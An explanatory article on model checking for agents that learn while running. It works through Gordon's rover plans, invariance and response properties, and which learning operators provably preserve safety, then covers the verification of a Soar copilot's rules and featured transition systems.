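# Model checking for systems that learn while they run

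## What is model checking, and what counts as a system that learns on line?

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether a system can break a stated rule. An engineer describes the system as a model with a finite number of states and writes the rule, known as a property, in a precise notation. A program called a model checker then searches every state the model can reach. It outputs "yes" if the property holds, and otherwise a counterexample, which is a run of the model that breaks the property. *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) reports that computer scientists invented the method in the 1980s to analyse communication protocols, and that hardware designers now use it routinely on digital circuits.

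Model checking can find serious errors. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) cites a control system meant to make buildings more resistant to earthquakes. A model checker uncovered a fault that would have made the system worsen the vibrations instead of damping them.

A model checker's verdict covers only the model it searched. Software that learns while in use keeps changing, and after each change the old verdict may no longer apply. Gordon's paper addresses this problem for agents that revise their own plans in the field.

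Model checking is related to several other verification methods. Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, so it does not show what happens on other inputs. Run-time monitoring inspects a program as it executes and detects misbehaviour in the runs that actually occur. Theorem proving establishes a property by logical deduction, usually with an expert guiding the software, and can handle systems with infinitely many states.

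### Three small plans

Gordon's running example is a planetary mission with three machines. A far rover, F, collects samples and data at a distance. An intermediary rover, I, carries them to a lander, L, which transmits data to Earth. Each machine follows a plan, which is a finite-state automaton: a set of states, the actions the machine may take in each state, and the conditions for each transition from one state to another. The plans have no end point, and the machines execute them for as long as the mission lasts.

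L has three states (TRANSMITTING, RECEIVING and PAUSING) and three actions (transmit, receive and pause). Its next state depends on its own action and on I's action, which it observes. The table gives L's whole plan. Each row is a current state of L, each column is a pair of actions that I and L take in one time step, and each cell gives L's next state. A 0 means the combination cannot occur, because L does not take that action in that state.

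| L's state | I receives, L transmits | I receives, L receives | I receives, L pauses | I delivers, L transmits | I delivers, L receives | I delivers, L pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRANSMITTING | RECEIVING | 0 | PAUSING | TRANSMITTING | 0 | TRANSMITTING |
| RECEIVING | 0 | TRANSMITTING | 0 | 0 | RECEIVING | 0 |
| PAUSING | 0 | 0 | RECEIVING | 0 | 0 | TRANSMITTING |

Gordon's version has twelve columns because it also lists whether F collects or delivers, which makes no difference to L. The state names are only labels for parts of the job. For example, L may pause while in TRANSMITTING.

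Each rover has two states. In COLLECTING, rover F may collect or deliver. It stays there if it collects while rover I delivers, and otherwise moves to DELIVERING, where it can only deliver. It returns to COLLECTING once rover I delivers. In RECEIVING, rover I can only receive. It moves to DELIVERING when F delivers and L transmits in the same step. In DELIVERING, it can only deliver. It stays there if L transmits, and otherwise returns to RECEIVING.

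A plan often allows more than one action in a state without specifying which one the machine will pick. That choice might depend on sensor readings. Gordon deliberately leaves out how the choice is made, because the properties concern every sequence of actions that the plan allows.

### The product of the plans

To check how the machines behave together, the checker needs one automaton for all three. This is the product. Its states are triples, one state from each plan, and its initial states are triples of initial states. A joint transition exists when all three plans allow it on the same joint action. In symbols, if M(v, v′) is the condition for moving from v to v′ in a single plan, the condition for the joint move is

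M(v₁, v₁′) ∧ M(v₂, v₂′) ∧ M(v₃, v₃′),

where ∧ means "and". The product assumes that the machines move in step: at each tick every machine takes an action, observes the actions that matter to it, and then changes state.

Gordon abbreviates joint states with capital letters and joint actions with lowercase letters, in the order F, I, L. CRT is the state in which F is COLLECTING, I is RECEIVING and L is TRANSMITTING. The action drt means that F delivers, I receives and L transmits. Taking drt in CRT leads to DDR, since F and I move to DELIVERING and L moves to RECEIVING.

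There are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states. F starts in COLLECTING and I in RECEIVING, while L may start in any of its three states. Working through the plans from those starting points reaches only seven of the twelve:

| Joint state | Possible joint actions and next states |
|---|---|
| CRT | crt → DRR; drt → DDR; crp → DRP; drp → DRP |
| CRR | crr → DRT; drr → DRT |
| CRP | crp → DRR; drp → DRR |
| DRT | drt → DDR; drp → DRP |
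| DRR | drr → DRT |
| DRP | drp → DRR |
| DDR | ddr → CRR |

A model checker needs to distinguish the states a system can reach from those that exist only in its description. A forbidden action in an unreachable state does no harm, and a checker that counted it as an error would reject good plans.

### Properties in words and in symbols

A property is a precise statement of what the system must always, never or eventually do. Engineers usually write properties in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Two of these operators are enough here, □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"). The symbol ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then".

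An invariance property has the form □¬p: at no step does p happen. Gordon's first property, P1, is that I never delivers while L transmits:

P1 = □¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit).

Its purpose is to keep L from taking in new data while it is still sending older data to Earth.

A response property has the form □(p → ◇q): whenever the trigger p happens, the response q happens in the same step or at some later one. The second property, P2, requires that every delivery by F leads eventually to L receiving:

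P2 = □(F-deliver → ◇L-receive).

"Eventually" means after some finite number of steps, with no deadline. A plan in which L received a million steps later would still satisfy P2. Gordon's method does not cover properties with time limits. P2 also requires only that L performs the receiving action at some point after F has delivered, and does not track any particular sample.

A plan S satisfies a property P, written S ⊨ P, if P is true of every infinite sequence of actions that S allows. Although the three plans are small, Gordon doubts that most readers could tell by inspecting them whether their product satisfies P1 and P2. Her model checker verifies that it satisfies both.

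### Checking an invariance property

A violation of an invariance property happens at a single step, so the checker only has to examine each reachable state once. It determines whether any forbidden action is possible there, regardless of how the system reached that state.

The checker uses depth-first search to look for states that allow a forbidden action. It marks every state as unvisited and begins at an initial state. It marks that state as visited, tests it, and moves on to an unvisited successor, where it does the same. When a state has no unvisited successors left, the search backs up to the previous state and tries the next branch. After searching all the states it can reach from one initial state, it goes on to the others. The search must stop because the number of states is finite.

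P1 forbids the two joint actions in which I delivers and L transmits, cdt and ddt. Starting from CRT, the search can go to DRR, then DRT, DDR and CRR. The only successor of CRR is DRT, which is already marked, so the search backs up to DRT and finds DRP. No new states follow from there, and only the initial state CRP remains. P1 holds because, of the seven states, I delivers only in DDR, where L can only receive.

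A small edit to L's plan breaks it. Suppose L stays in TRANSMITTING when it transmits while I receives, so that the first cell of L's table changes from RECEIVING to TRANSMITTING. As Gordon points out, the action drt then leads from CRT to DDT, a state that the original plans never reached. In DDT, I must deliver and L is free to transmit. The counterexample has two steps, drt and then ddt. It shows which transition let the system into the bad state, which helps whoever has to repair the plan. The edited row contains no new I-deliver and I's plan has not changed, so the fault appears only in the product.

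### Checking a response property

The same search does not work for P2, because a violation of P2 is an infinite run in which F delivers and L never receives afterwards. At any single step, the response might still come.

To find such runs, checkers build an automaton for the negated property, ¬P, which accepts exactly the sequences that break P. For P2, this automaton needs a waiting state 1 and a state 2, which it enters when F delivers without L receiving in the same step. It stays in state 2 until L receives. Gordon uses a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite sequence if the run visits a marked state infinitely often. Here the marked state, which she calls "bad", is state 2. If the automaton stays there forever, L never receives in response to F's delivery.

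The checker then takes the product of the plan and the automaton for ¬P, treating the latter as if it were one more agent. The runs that this combined automaton accepts are those that the plan allows and the property forbids. If 𝓛(S) stands for the set of sequences that S allows, then

S ⊨ P if and only if 𝓛(S ⊗ ¬P) = ∅,

where ⊗ denotes the product and ∅ the empty set.

It remains to decide whether an infinite bad run exists without following one for ever. In a finite automaton every infinite run must come back to some state it has already visited, so the question becomes whether some bad state lies on a cycle that the system can reach. The algorithm that Gordon adopts, which the widely used model checker Spin also employs, finds out with one search nested inside another:

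1. Search depth first from the initial states, as for an invariance property.
2. On reaching a bad state, store it as the "seed" and start a second search from it.
3. If the second search returns to the seed, report an error. The path to the seed, followed by the cycle repeated for ever, is the counterexample.
4. If it does not, resume the first search, and stop when no unvisited states remain.

In the rover example, every cycle passes through a state in which L is RECEIVING and can only receive. So no run can stay in state 2 forever, and P2 holds.

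It would fail if agent I had a slightly different plan. Suppose agent I also moved to DELIVERING when F delivered and L paused. The action drp would then lead from CRT to DDP, and ddp would lead back to CRT. F could deliver at every step of this loop while L alternated between TRANSMITTING and PAUSING and never received. The first search would reach DDP with the property automaton in state 2 and take that pair as its seed. The second search would go on to CRT, with the automaton still in state 2, and then return to the seed.

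Gordon's version of this check uses what she calls a First-Response property, under which only the first trigger in each run must receive its response. She uses it because her implementation needs a deterministic automaton, one in which each action leads to exactly one next state, and no finite deterministic Büchi automaton exists for the negation of a full response property. First-Response is in general weaker than P2, but the two were equivalent in her experiments because of how she generated the plans.

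Both algorithms are sound and complete for the properties they handle. A sound check never passes a system that breaks the property, and a complete check never rejects one that satisfies it. This guarantee covers only the model. If L sometimes misidentifies what I is doing, or the machines fall out of sync, the real mission can behave in ways the product does not include.

### State explosion

The main practical obstacle is the size of the product. The number of joint states is the number of states in each plan multiplied together, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents. This is usually called state explosion.

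The rovers have 12 joint states. Gordon's experiments used three plans of up to 45 states each, which gives up to 45³ = 91,125 joint states. With 12 joint actions, the product's transition table has up to 1,093,500 entries. A fourth plan of the same size would raise the number of joint states to about 4.1 million, and a fifth to about 185 million.

Checking a response property costs more again. The automaton for the negated property multiplies the number of states, and the nested search may have to go through the table once for each bad state on top of the first pass. In the worst case the work grows with

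(b + 1) × (number of joint states) × (number of property states) × (number of joint actions),

where b is the number of bad states in the combined automaton. For an invariance property the corresponding figure is just the number of joint states times the number of joint actions.

The most common way to reduce the load is abstraction, which means leaving out of the model whatever has no bearing on the property. Menzies and Pecheur warn that this can also remove details that do matter, so finding a model that is both small and accurate usually takes several attempts. Symbolic model checking represents large sets of states with compact formulas instead of listing the states one by one. By 1994 researchers had used such reduction techniques to check a system with 10¹²⁰ states. That result is a poor guide to whether other systems can be checked, because many of the techniques apply only to certain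 kinds of model, and Gordon found few of them fully automatic. When the state space is too large to search completely, a model checker can still search part of it for errors, but it cannot prove that there are none.

### Learning before release and learning on line

If a system finishes learning before release, a model checker can examine it as a fixed system, regardless of how it learned, and the result holds until someone changes the system. On-line learning changes a system's behaviour while it is in use, so the running system can differ from the one that was checked.

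Neighbouring fields use slightly different definitions. *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (Maes, 1994) calls agents adaptive if they improve their competence at their goals through experience, which could happen before or after release. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Müller and colleagues, 2014) defines a self-adaptive system as one that modifies its behaviour at run time. The second definition includes systems that learn nothing, such as a controller that switches between two prepared modes. The controller's designer can put both modes and the switch into a single model and check them together before release. On-line learning is harder to check because the later behaviour may be absent from the original model.

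Gordon's agents use evolutionary learning, a method that imitates selection, in both periods. Before release, each agent starts with a population of randomly generated plans. The algorithm repeatedly selects parent plans, changes them at random, scores the offspring with a "fitness function" and returns those that are fit enough to the population. A model checker then examines the resulting plans, and any plan that fails needs repair before the agents go into the field.

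On line, each agent keeps a single plan and makes one change to it at a time, on the assumption that its surroundings shift gradually. In Gordon's implementation, a change can be as small as a new value in one cell of a transition table, like the edit that broke P1. Each defined kind of change is called a learning operator. Gordon proves in advance that some operators preserve a class of properties, and these are called safe learning operators. For example, if L's transmitter is damaged, L can safely delete the action of transmitting from its plan. After any operator not proven safe, the system needs re-verification, which may be incremental, covering only what the change could have affected.

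Some learning does not change the plan. Suppose L learns to pause more often than it transmits when both are allowed. The permitted sequences stay the same, and the verdicts on P1 and P2 already covered every choice L might make, so those verdicts still hold. This kind of learning matters to model checking when the property concerns how likely something is or how much of a resource, such as time or energy, it uses.

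Much reinforcement learning is of this kind. An agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after them, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that bring more reward over time. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Learning changes the policy, so the policy keeps changing if the agent continues to learn after release.

Gordon's plans contain no probabilities, which she names as a limitation. The simplest model with probabilities is the Markov chain, a set of states in which each move has a fixed probability that depends only on the current state. A Markov chain would describe L's transmissions to Earth if each had an independent 0.9 chance of getting through and L tried again after every failure. The chance of three failures in a row would then be 0.1³, or one in a thousand.

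A Markov decision process adds choice. In each state s the agent selects an action a, and chance then decides the next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). L would face such a process if it could either transmit at once through a dust storm or wait for the storm to pass. Reinforcement learning commonly takes a Markov decision process as its picture of the world. Once the policy π is fixed, with π(a | s) the probability of choosing a in s, the choices disappear and what remains is a Markov chain:

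P_π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a).

Probabilistic model checking works on both kinds of model and computes the probability or expected cost of a behaviour. It gives a single value for a Markov chain, while for a Markov decision process it can give the highest and lowest values that any policy could produce, including policies the agent has not yet learned.

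## Why does on-line learning call for an automatic checker?

An adaptive system changes its own logic at run time, and Menzies and Pecheur point out that this can make any earlier certification obsolete. In the rover example, changing one cell of L's table was enough to break P1.

It is hard to tell in advance which changes will do this. Gordon made random changes to randomly generated plans and counted the resulting errors. Changes that sent one transition to a different state caused no errors in her recorded runs, although she had seen them cause errors on other occasions. Changes that permitted one extra joint action broke an invariance property in about one run in five when each plan had 25 states, and in about one in fifteen when each had 45. A real learner does not make changes at random, so its error rate could be different. But even a low error rate is a reason to check every change,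 because harmful changes look much like the others.

A change can also do damage far from the component that changed. Gordon recounts a breakdown in New York in 1991, when demand overloaded the local electric utilities and AT&T tried to help by putting its own generators on the grid. By her account, this caused a local power overload that cut off AT&T's supply and brought down its regional communications network. The failure then spread to other networks across the country, including air traffic control. People made that change by hand, but she expected software to make more such changes in future.

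If every learning step may change what the system does, the system has to be checked again after each step. A human reviewer often can't work at that pace and be available whenever a change occurs. Menzies and Pecheur describe Remote Agent, NASA software that controlled a probe 60 million miles from Earth, and note that deep-space probes can be hours away from any help from mission control.

Automated tests run after each change would only sample a system's behaviour. DARPA, the US defence research agency, quotes a 2015 strategy report from the Office of the Secretary of Defense that calls testing all possible states and inputs "an unachievable goal" for autonomous systems. DARPA aims for "continual assurance", meaning methods that keep guaranteeing safety properties while a system learns.

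A model checker suits on-line learning because other software can run it. On a finite model, the search always terminates and needs no guidance, and a program can use a counterexample to choose a different change.

### Gordon's loop

Gordon builds these features into a loop of eight steps:

1. Form a plan for each agent. An engineer can write it, or an evolutionary algorithm can develop it in a simulated environment.
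2. Combine the plans into a product.
3. Check the product against the required properties.
4. If a property fails, repair the plans.
5. Put the agents into the field, where they execute their plans and change them as needed.
6. After a change, form the product again.
7. Check the new product.
8. If a property fails, use the counterexample to choose another learning operator or to repair the plan in some other way.

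The agents then go back to executing and learning, and the cycle continues for as long as they are in use.

The machine with the most computing power, L in the rover example, does the checking. If all three machines share one joint plan, L applies the learning to it, checks it, repairs it if necessary and sends out copies. If each machine has its own plan, each learns separately and sends its plan to L, which forms the product of the plans and checks it. The machines take turns to learn, so L never has to handle several changes at once. When a check fails, one or more machines repair their own plans.

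The properties hold throughout only if the agents follow the old plan until the new one has passed the check. This is reasonable when their surroundings change slowly, but sometimes an agent has to change its plan because it can no longer carry out the old one. For example, if L's transmitter breaks, L cannot keep transmitting while the new plan is checked.

### Before learning, after a change and during execution

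Checking before learning begins covers steps 2 to 4 of the loop. This is also when to prove that a learning operator is safe. An agent that applies a safe operator can skip steps 6 to 8, so L could delete the transmitting action from its plan and stop transmitting at once.

Checking after any other change covers steps 6 to 8. It happens during the mission, so speed matters more than it does for the check before release.

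A run-time monitor that watches actions as they happen could enforce P1 by stopping L from transmitting whenever I was about to deliver. Gordon considers such a check for a single agent and objects that it gives no assurance that the plan is still good without the blocked action. Response properties such as P2 are even harder to monitor. The response might always come later, so a monitor can never establish from the run alone that P2 has failed. A model checker can search the whole plan.

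Menzies and Pecheur describe another way to protect a running system, which is to place filters around the learner. One filter rejects incoming data that is too unlike what the learner has handled before, and another looks for unusual output. In an example from a flight simulator, the data from one type of failure fell mostly within the familiar range, while much of the data from another fell well outside it. In the second case, it might be suitable to hand control to the pilot. These filters need no model of the learner's plan, but they detect only what is unfamiliar, so they can miss a familiar input that leads to a forbidden action.

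### From a counterexample to a repair

A repair program could compare P1's counterexample, drt followed by ddt, with the latest change and find that drt uses the edited cell, which now keeps L in TRANSMITTING. The simplest response is to undo the edit.

The program could instead try PAUSING, the one remaining state for that cell. The action drt would then lead from CRT to DDP, where L can only pause while I delivers, and P1 would hold again in every reachable state. But P2 would fail, because the action ddp leads from DDP back to CRT, and F can keep delivering in this loop without L ever receiving. The next check would return the loop as a new counterexample.

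Removing the transmit action from L's plan would satisfy both properties, but L would then never send anything to Earth. A repair program therefore needs both a list of properties and a measure of how well a plan does its job. It also has to check each attempted repair, because a change that fixes one property can violate another.

Gordon left automatic repair, both before release and in the field, to future work. She suggested borrowing from existing methods that use counterexamples to revise logical theories, and comparing the time a repair takes with the time needed to try another learning operator and check again. Another open question was how best to re-check a plan after several changes are made together.

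An agent without a repair method can still reject a change and try another. With some of Gordon's faster checks, this is the only option, because they don't give enough information to repair the plan. Rejecting changes preserves the agent's properties, but the agent may never find a change that also meets its need.

Gordon has run the loop in two programs. In one, the rovers are agents that learn in turn, each with its own plan. The other is a board game in which one of two players evolved its strategy and a checker looked for a certain kind of cyclic behaviour on the board. She describes her experience with the game as initial, and neither program had to handle the sensor errors or timing faults of a real mission.

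### Checking the rules of an automated copilot

A different design keeps learning separate from the agent in use. It uses Soar, a framework for building agents that follow rules of the form "if these conditions hold, take this action". A Soar agent can learn by creating new rules, combining several rules into one (chunking), or using reinforcement learning to change which rules it prefers. Members of the Soar project told Gordon that chunking alone could make a system substantially less predictable.

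Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues present the design in a poster, *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*. They write an existing pilot's checklist as a graph, and a Soar agent uses reinforcement learning off line to find the best path through it. The path becomes a set of new rules. A model checker examines these rules, and only then does the on-line agent use them. The poster lists three properties for the checklist agent:

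- It starts checking items within a certain number of steps.
- It checks every item on the list.
- It completes the cycle within a given range of steps.

Two of these set limits on time, which Gordon's method cannot handle. The poster does not report verdicts for any of them.

*Formal Assurance for Cooperative Intelligent Autonomous Agents* (Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues, 2018) tests the translation more fully. Its Soar agent acts as a copilot during takeoff, making the standard callouts and watching for engine failure while a human pilot flies the aircraft and remains responsible for it. Beyond a speed called V1, the takeoff should continue because the aircraft would probably overrun the runway if the pilot tried to stop. The team encoded the normal and engine-failure procedures as 15 rules.

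A program then translated the rules into timed automata, which are finite automata with clocks, so that the model checker Uppaal could work on them. Each rule became a small automaton with two states, Start and Run. The automaton could move from Start to Run when the rule's conditions held, and the rule's actions became variable updates made during that move. A separate scheduler automaton controlled when the rules fired and checked after each firing whether the agent had reached its goal. The researchers also had to supply a simple model of how the aircraft's speed changes, because the rules respond to airspeed.

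They checked four properties:

- When airspeed reaches 80 knots, the copilot goes on to make the "airspeed alive" callout.
- Every run eventually includes that callout.
- Every run eventually includes the "rotate" callout, which tells the pilot to raise the nose.
- If an engine fails below the threshold speed, the copilot abandons the takeoff.

The last property held in the engine-failure model. The check of the first property, on the model of a normal takeoff, stopped with an error because a counter had gone out of range. Soar treats a cycle in which nothing changes as an impasse, so the designers had added the counter, with no upper limit, to force a change while the agent waited for new data. When the agent ran in Soar, some event had always occurred before the counter overflowed, so the fault had never appeared. Bhattacharyya and colleagues concluded that a long enough period without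 events could make the copilot time out.

This is good evidence that checking translated rules can uncover faults that running the agent does not. It is weaker evidence about learning, because people wrote the 15 rules from existing procedures. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say that learning that changes the rules is difficult to translate, and they left its verification to future work. Their translator also covered only part of Soar. For example, it handled two of the twelve kinds of preference Soar uses to rank possible actions, and it could not yet translate mathematical operations. If a learner produced a rule outside this subset, it would have to discard the rule or wait for someone to extend the translator.

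A later paper, *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, translates Soar agents for another model checker, nuXmv. The paper also models how the person and the machine work together and analyses what happens when components fail.

### Models, properties and time

An automatic search still needs a model, and building one can take far longer than checking it. In 1997, a NASA team checked part of Remote Agent with the model checker Spin. According to Menzies and Pecheur, the verification took less than a week, but building the model by hand from the program's code took about a month and a half of work. If people had to repeat that work after each change, an automatic search would be little help to a system that learns on line.

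This difficulty is smaller when the system runs directly from a model. Gordon's agents execute finite-state automata, so a change to the plan is already a change to the model. Menzies and Pecheur describe a similar example, Livingstone, which is NASA software that diagnoses faults using a model of the equipment. A translator converts Livingstone's models for the checker SMV and converts the counterexamples back. Engineers at Kennedy Space Center used the translator on a system designed to make rocket propellant from the Martian atmosphere, and SMV could process the model in under a minute.

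The model must also match the world, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* notes that even the best models are incomplete. An agent may be learning because it has met conditions that its designers left out of the model. The checker can then confirm that the new plan is safe in the old model, but the plan may still be unsafe in the world.

People still have to write the properties, and a checker can reject a harmful change only if one of those properties rules out the harm. Gordon took her title from Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to harm a human or to allow harm through inaction. She considers the law too general to implement directly and suggests testable rules such as "Never delete a user's file".

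Finally, an automatic check can be too slow. In Gordon's experiments with 45-state plans, a complete re-check of a response property took well under a second after one type of change, but averaged about 48 minutes after another type that introduced many errors. At the slower rate, the agents could check only about 30 changes a day. If they learned faster, they would have to delay changes or act on unchecked plans.

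## Which changes can be proved safe before learning begins?

An agent can skip the re-check if its designers have already proved that the kind of change it is making does no harm. Gordon supplies such proofs for small edits to finite-state plans. By her definition, a learning operator o is safe for a property P if, for every plan S,

S ⊨ P implies o(S) ⊨ P.

A safe operator keeps the properties that a plan already has, but it does not repair a plan that lacked them.

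### Four basic edits

Gordon builds her operators from four edits: deleting a transition, narrowing a transition's condition so that fewer actions trigger it, adding a transition where none existed, and widening a transition's condition.

In the TRANSMITTING row of L's table, only one cell leads to RECEIVING, so emptying it deletes that transition. Two cells lead back to TRANSMITTING, so emptying one of them only narrows the condition for staying in that state.

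Other operators combine these edits. Deleting an action removes it from every transition that leaves a given state. Moving a condition takes it from one transition and gives it to another that leaves the same state. In a table, this means overwriting one next state with another. Gordon leaves out creating and removing states, because these changes affect a property only through the transitions attached to those states.

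### Removing behaviour

Suppose a learner adds a transition to a plan or widens a condition. All the old transitions are still there, so every run that the plan allowed before is still possible. The set of permitted action sequences, 𝓛(S), can grow but can't shrink. Deleting and narrowing reverse these edits, so if S′ is the plan after a deletion or a narrowing,

𝓛(S′) ⊆ 𝓛(S).

Every sequence in 𝓛(S′) is also in 𝓛(S), so if every sequence in 𝓛(S) satisfies P, then S′ ⊨ P. This holds for any requirement on each run taken by itself, including invariance, response and every other property that linear temporal logic can express.

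Deleting a transition preserves response properties too. Every remaining run was also a run of the old plan, where every trigger received its response. Gordon expects some readers to doubt this because the deleted transition may have been on the path from a trigger to its response, but the runs that used that transition disappear with it.

Adding and widening have no such guarantee, because they can create runs that nobody has checked. The simplest failure is a new transition that leaves a reachable state and has a forbidden action in its condition.

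### Moving a condition

A move removes behaviour in one place and adds it in another. The removal is always safe, so any harm comes from the addition.

An invariance property depends only on which actions can occur in reachable states. Gordon proves that an operator is safe for all invariance properties if and only if it can't make any new state or action reachable. For example, moving an action from one transition out of a state v to another existing transition out of v preserves every invariance property, because the plan already allowed the action in v and could already reach the state where the action now leads.

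The same is true if the action now keeps the plan in v, an operator Gordon calls "stay". She suggests it for an agent that temporarily cannot proceed, such as rover I when it is stuck at the lander and cannot meet F. But if a move creates a transition to another state, that state may have been unreachable before and may allow a forbidden action.

Response properties are more fragile. Gordon's counterexample uses the property □(a → ◇d). In the original plan, the action b leads to STATE2. There, e keeps the plan in STATE2, while a takes it to STATE3, after which d always follows. The learner deletes the transition to STATE3 and moves its condition to the loop at STATE2, which now accepts e or a. The plan therefore allows the sequence

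b, a, a, a, …

in which a occurs for ever and d never does. No new state or action has become reachable, so the same edit leaves every invariance property intact. Gordon concludes that no operator can be guaranteed safe for response properties if it can introduce a new run that ends by repeating the same actions endlessly. All her moves can do this.

The rovers could have the same problem if they shared one joint plan. Suppose the learner changed the action drt in state CRT so that the machines stayed in CRT instead of moving to DDR. P1 would still hold, because I still only receives in CRT. But P2 would fail, because F could now deliver at every step while L kept transmitting.

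The table summarises the results. "May break" means that the operator has no general guarantee, but many individual uses of it may still be harmless. The last column applies when each agent keeps and edits its own plan.

| Change | Invariance, single plan | Response, single plan | Both classes, separate plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition, narrow its condition or delete an action | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
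| Add a transition, widen a condition or add an action | May break | May break | May break |
| Move a condition to an existing transition | Preserved | May break | May break |
| Stay in the current state | Preserved | May break | May break |
| Move a condition to a new transition | May break | May break | May break |

Gordon considers the results for moves significant because many important applications need only invariance checks.

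### When each agent learns separately

The results for a single plan hold when the learner edits the automaton that the checker verified. If each machine edits its own plan, an edit can affect the product automaton, which combines the plans, differently from how it affects the individual plan.

For example, in the edit that broke P1 earlier, L deletes its transition from TRANSMITTING to RECEIVING and stays in TRANSMITTING instead. In L's plan this is an ordinary "stay", so every invariance property of that plan survives. But P1 did not hold in L's plan even before the edit, because L's table allows it to transmit while I delivers. The table allows all six combinations of I's and L's actions, so the plan has no invariance property about those combinations that the proof could preserve.

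In the product, F and I both accept drt for the move from CRT to DDT. L's condition for remaining in TRANSMITTING originally excluded drt, so the joint transition did not exist. When L widens that condition to include drt, it adds the transition to the product.

Gordon states only that DDT becomes reachable. The failure of P1 there is inferred from the plans' transition conditions, which also show that P2 fails. After ddt, the machines are in CDT, where they can repeat cdt forever. In this run, F delivers at the start but L never receives.

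Removing behaviour remains safe however many agents learn. The product allows exactly the sequences that all the plans allow:

𝓛(S₁ ⊗ S₂ ⊗ S₃) = 𝓛(S₁) ∩ 𝓛(S₂) ∩ 𝓛(S₃).

Making one of the three sets smaller can't make their intersection larger. Each agent can therefore delete or narrow transitions on its own, even while the others do the same, and nobody has to form the product again. After any other change to a separate plan, the agents need to re-verify the product.

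### What deletion can still spoil

The proof for deletion covers only infinite runs, so it does not rule out a plan that gets stuck. Suppose L empties the cell for "I delivers, L receives" in its RECEIVING row. The machines can still take drt from CRT to DDR, where I must deliver and L must receive, but L's plan no longer gives a next state for that combination. F has delivered and L can't receive, yet P2 still counts as true because the stuck run is finite.

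If L also empties the other filled cell in that row, the product has no infinite runs, so it satisfies every property, including contradictory ones such as "L always pauses" and "L never pauses".

Gordon says a learner needs to check that its new plan still allows at least one run, and she was developing fast ways to do so. That check would catch the product with no runs but miss the edit that emptied only one cell, because the machines can still cycle through DRT, DRP and DRR. Her assumption that plans stay complete, with a next state for everything the other agents might do, gives better protection. If every plan is complete and keeps at least one action in each state, the product can always take another step. Each agent can check its own table for both conditions.

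A plan can remain complete and still lose useful behavior. When L's transmitter breaks and L deletes the transmit action, L can still pause in TRANSMITTING, so its plan remains complete, and P1 and P2 still hold. But rover I moves to DELIVERING only when F delivers and L transmits in the same step, so rover I never delivers again. The machines end up cycling through DRT, DRP and DRR. F keeps delivering, and L keeps performing its receiving action although rover I brings it nothing.

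Before the deletion, it always remained possible for I to deliver, because every reachable state had some path to DDR. Unlike P1 and P2, this property requires at least one suitable continuation from each state. Linear temporal logic cannot express this, because its formulas state requirements on each run separately, but branching-time logics can. In computation tree logic (CTL), for example, "q always remains possible" is written AG EF q. Deletion can break such a property by removing the only path to q, and Gordon's proof does not cover properties of this kind.

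An agent that may only delete actions also runs out of changes to learn. In the three plans, only two states offer a choice of action. F can collect or deliver in COLLECTING, and L can transmit or pause in TRANSMITTING. F and L can each delete one action, and any further deletion would leave a state with no action. None of the machines could respond to new conditions with an action its plan did not already allow.

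Designers can leave more room for learning by starting with a broad plan and letting the agent narrow it. The broad plan must satisfy every property with all its options available at once, which is hard if some options are safe only when others are switched off.

### Checking every foreseen configuration at once

If designers can list the ways a system may change, they can check each resulting version before release. But the number of versions doubles with each independent option. *A Decade of Featured Transition Systems* (Cordy, Devroey and colleagues, 2019) cites a team that tested all 26,256 versions of JHipster, a web-application generator with 48 options. The team needed eight person-months to set up the tests and 4,376 hours of computing time to run them.

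Software engineers call these options features. A featured transition system represents all the versions in one graph. It labels each transition with a Boolean formula over the features, and only versions that satisfy the formula can take the transition. A separate feature model defines which combinations of features are valid. The review's vending-machine example represents 12 versions in one graph. Only versions with the feature Tea can take the transition for choosing tea, and only versions without the feature FreeDrinks can take the transition for paying.

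An engineer obtains one version from the graph by removing every transition whose label that version does not satisfy. By Gordon's argument, any linear-time property that the full graph satisfies with its labels ignored therefore also holds in every version. But ignoring the labels allows runs that combine transitions from incompatible versions, so the full graph can violate a property that every version satisfies.

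The algorithm for featured transition systems avoids this by keeping track of which versions can reach each state. It adapts depth-first search:

1. Start from each initial state with the set of all valid versions.
2. When following a transition, keep only the versions that satisfy its label. If none are left, abandon that branch.
3. On reaching a new state, record the remaining versions there and continue.
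4. On returning to a state, continue only with versions not yet recorded there, and add them to the record.
5. Stop when no branch can add another version to any state.

The search follows many versions together and separates them only where their behavior differs. For properties such as P2, the checker combines this search with the search for bad cycles that it would use on a single system.

Suppose L has two optional features, which give four versions. Feature t allows it to transmit, and feature s makes it stay in TRANSMITTING after it transmits while I receives. From CRT, drt leads to DDR in the version with t but not s, and to DDT in the version with both. Only the version with both features reaches DDT, so the checker returns the formula t ∧ s and the counterexample drt, ddt. The other three versions satisfy P1, so L could switch among them before a mission without rechecking it.

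### Results for families of fixed versions

*Model checking software product lines with SNIP* (Classen, Cordy and colleagues, 2012) presents a checker that uses this algorithm. One of the paper's models describes a mine drainage pump that must not run indefinitely when methane is present. In the first check, every version that could both start the pump and detect high water violated this property. The counterexamples all arose because the controller could keep reading other messages and ignore the methane alarm for ever.

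The team then added the assumption that the controller reads each type of message infinitely often. Under this assumption, every version with the methane alarm satisfied the property. A version with no runs that meet the assumption would pass trivially, so the team also checked for such runs and confirmed that all versions have them.

The mine pump has 128 versions. Modeling each one separately takes 889,252 states in total, while the single featured transition system that covers them all has 21,177, about 42 times fewer.

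The savings were smaller for a protocol that transfers files between spacecraft and ground stations. It had 56 versions, and checking them together was between 1.33 and 2.23 times as fast as checking them separately with the same tool. The number of states fell by 37% on average. The most demanding check, which looked for deadlocks, used more memory when the versions were checked together (395 megabytes) than when they were checked separately (337 megabytes).

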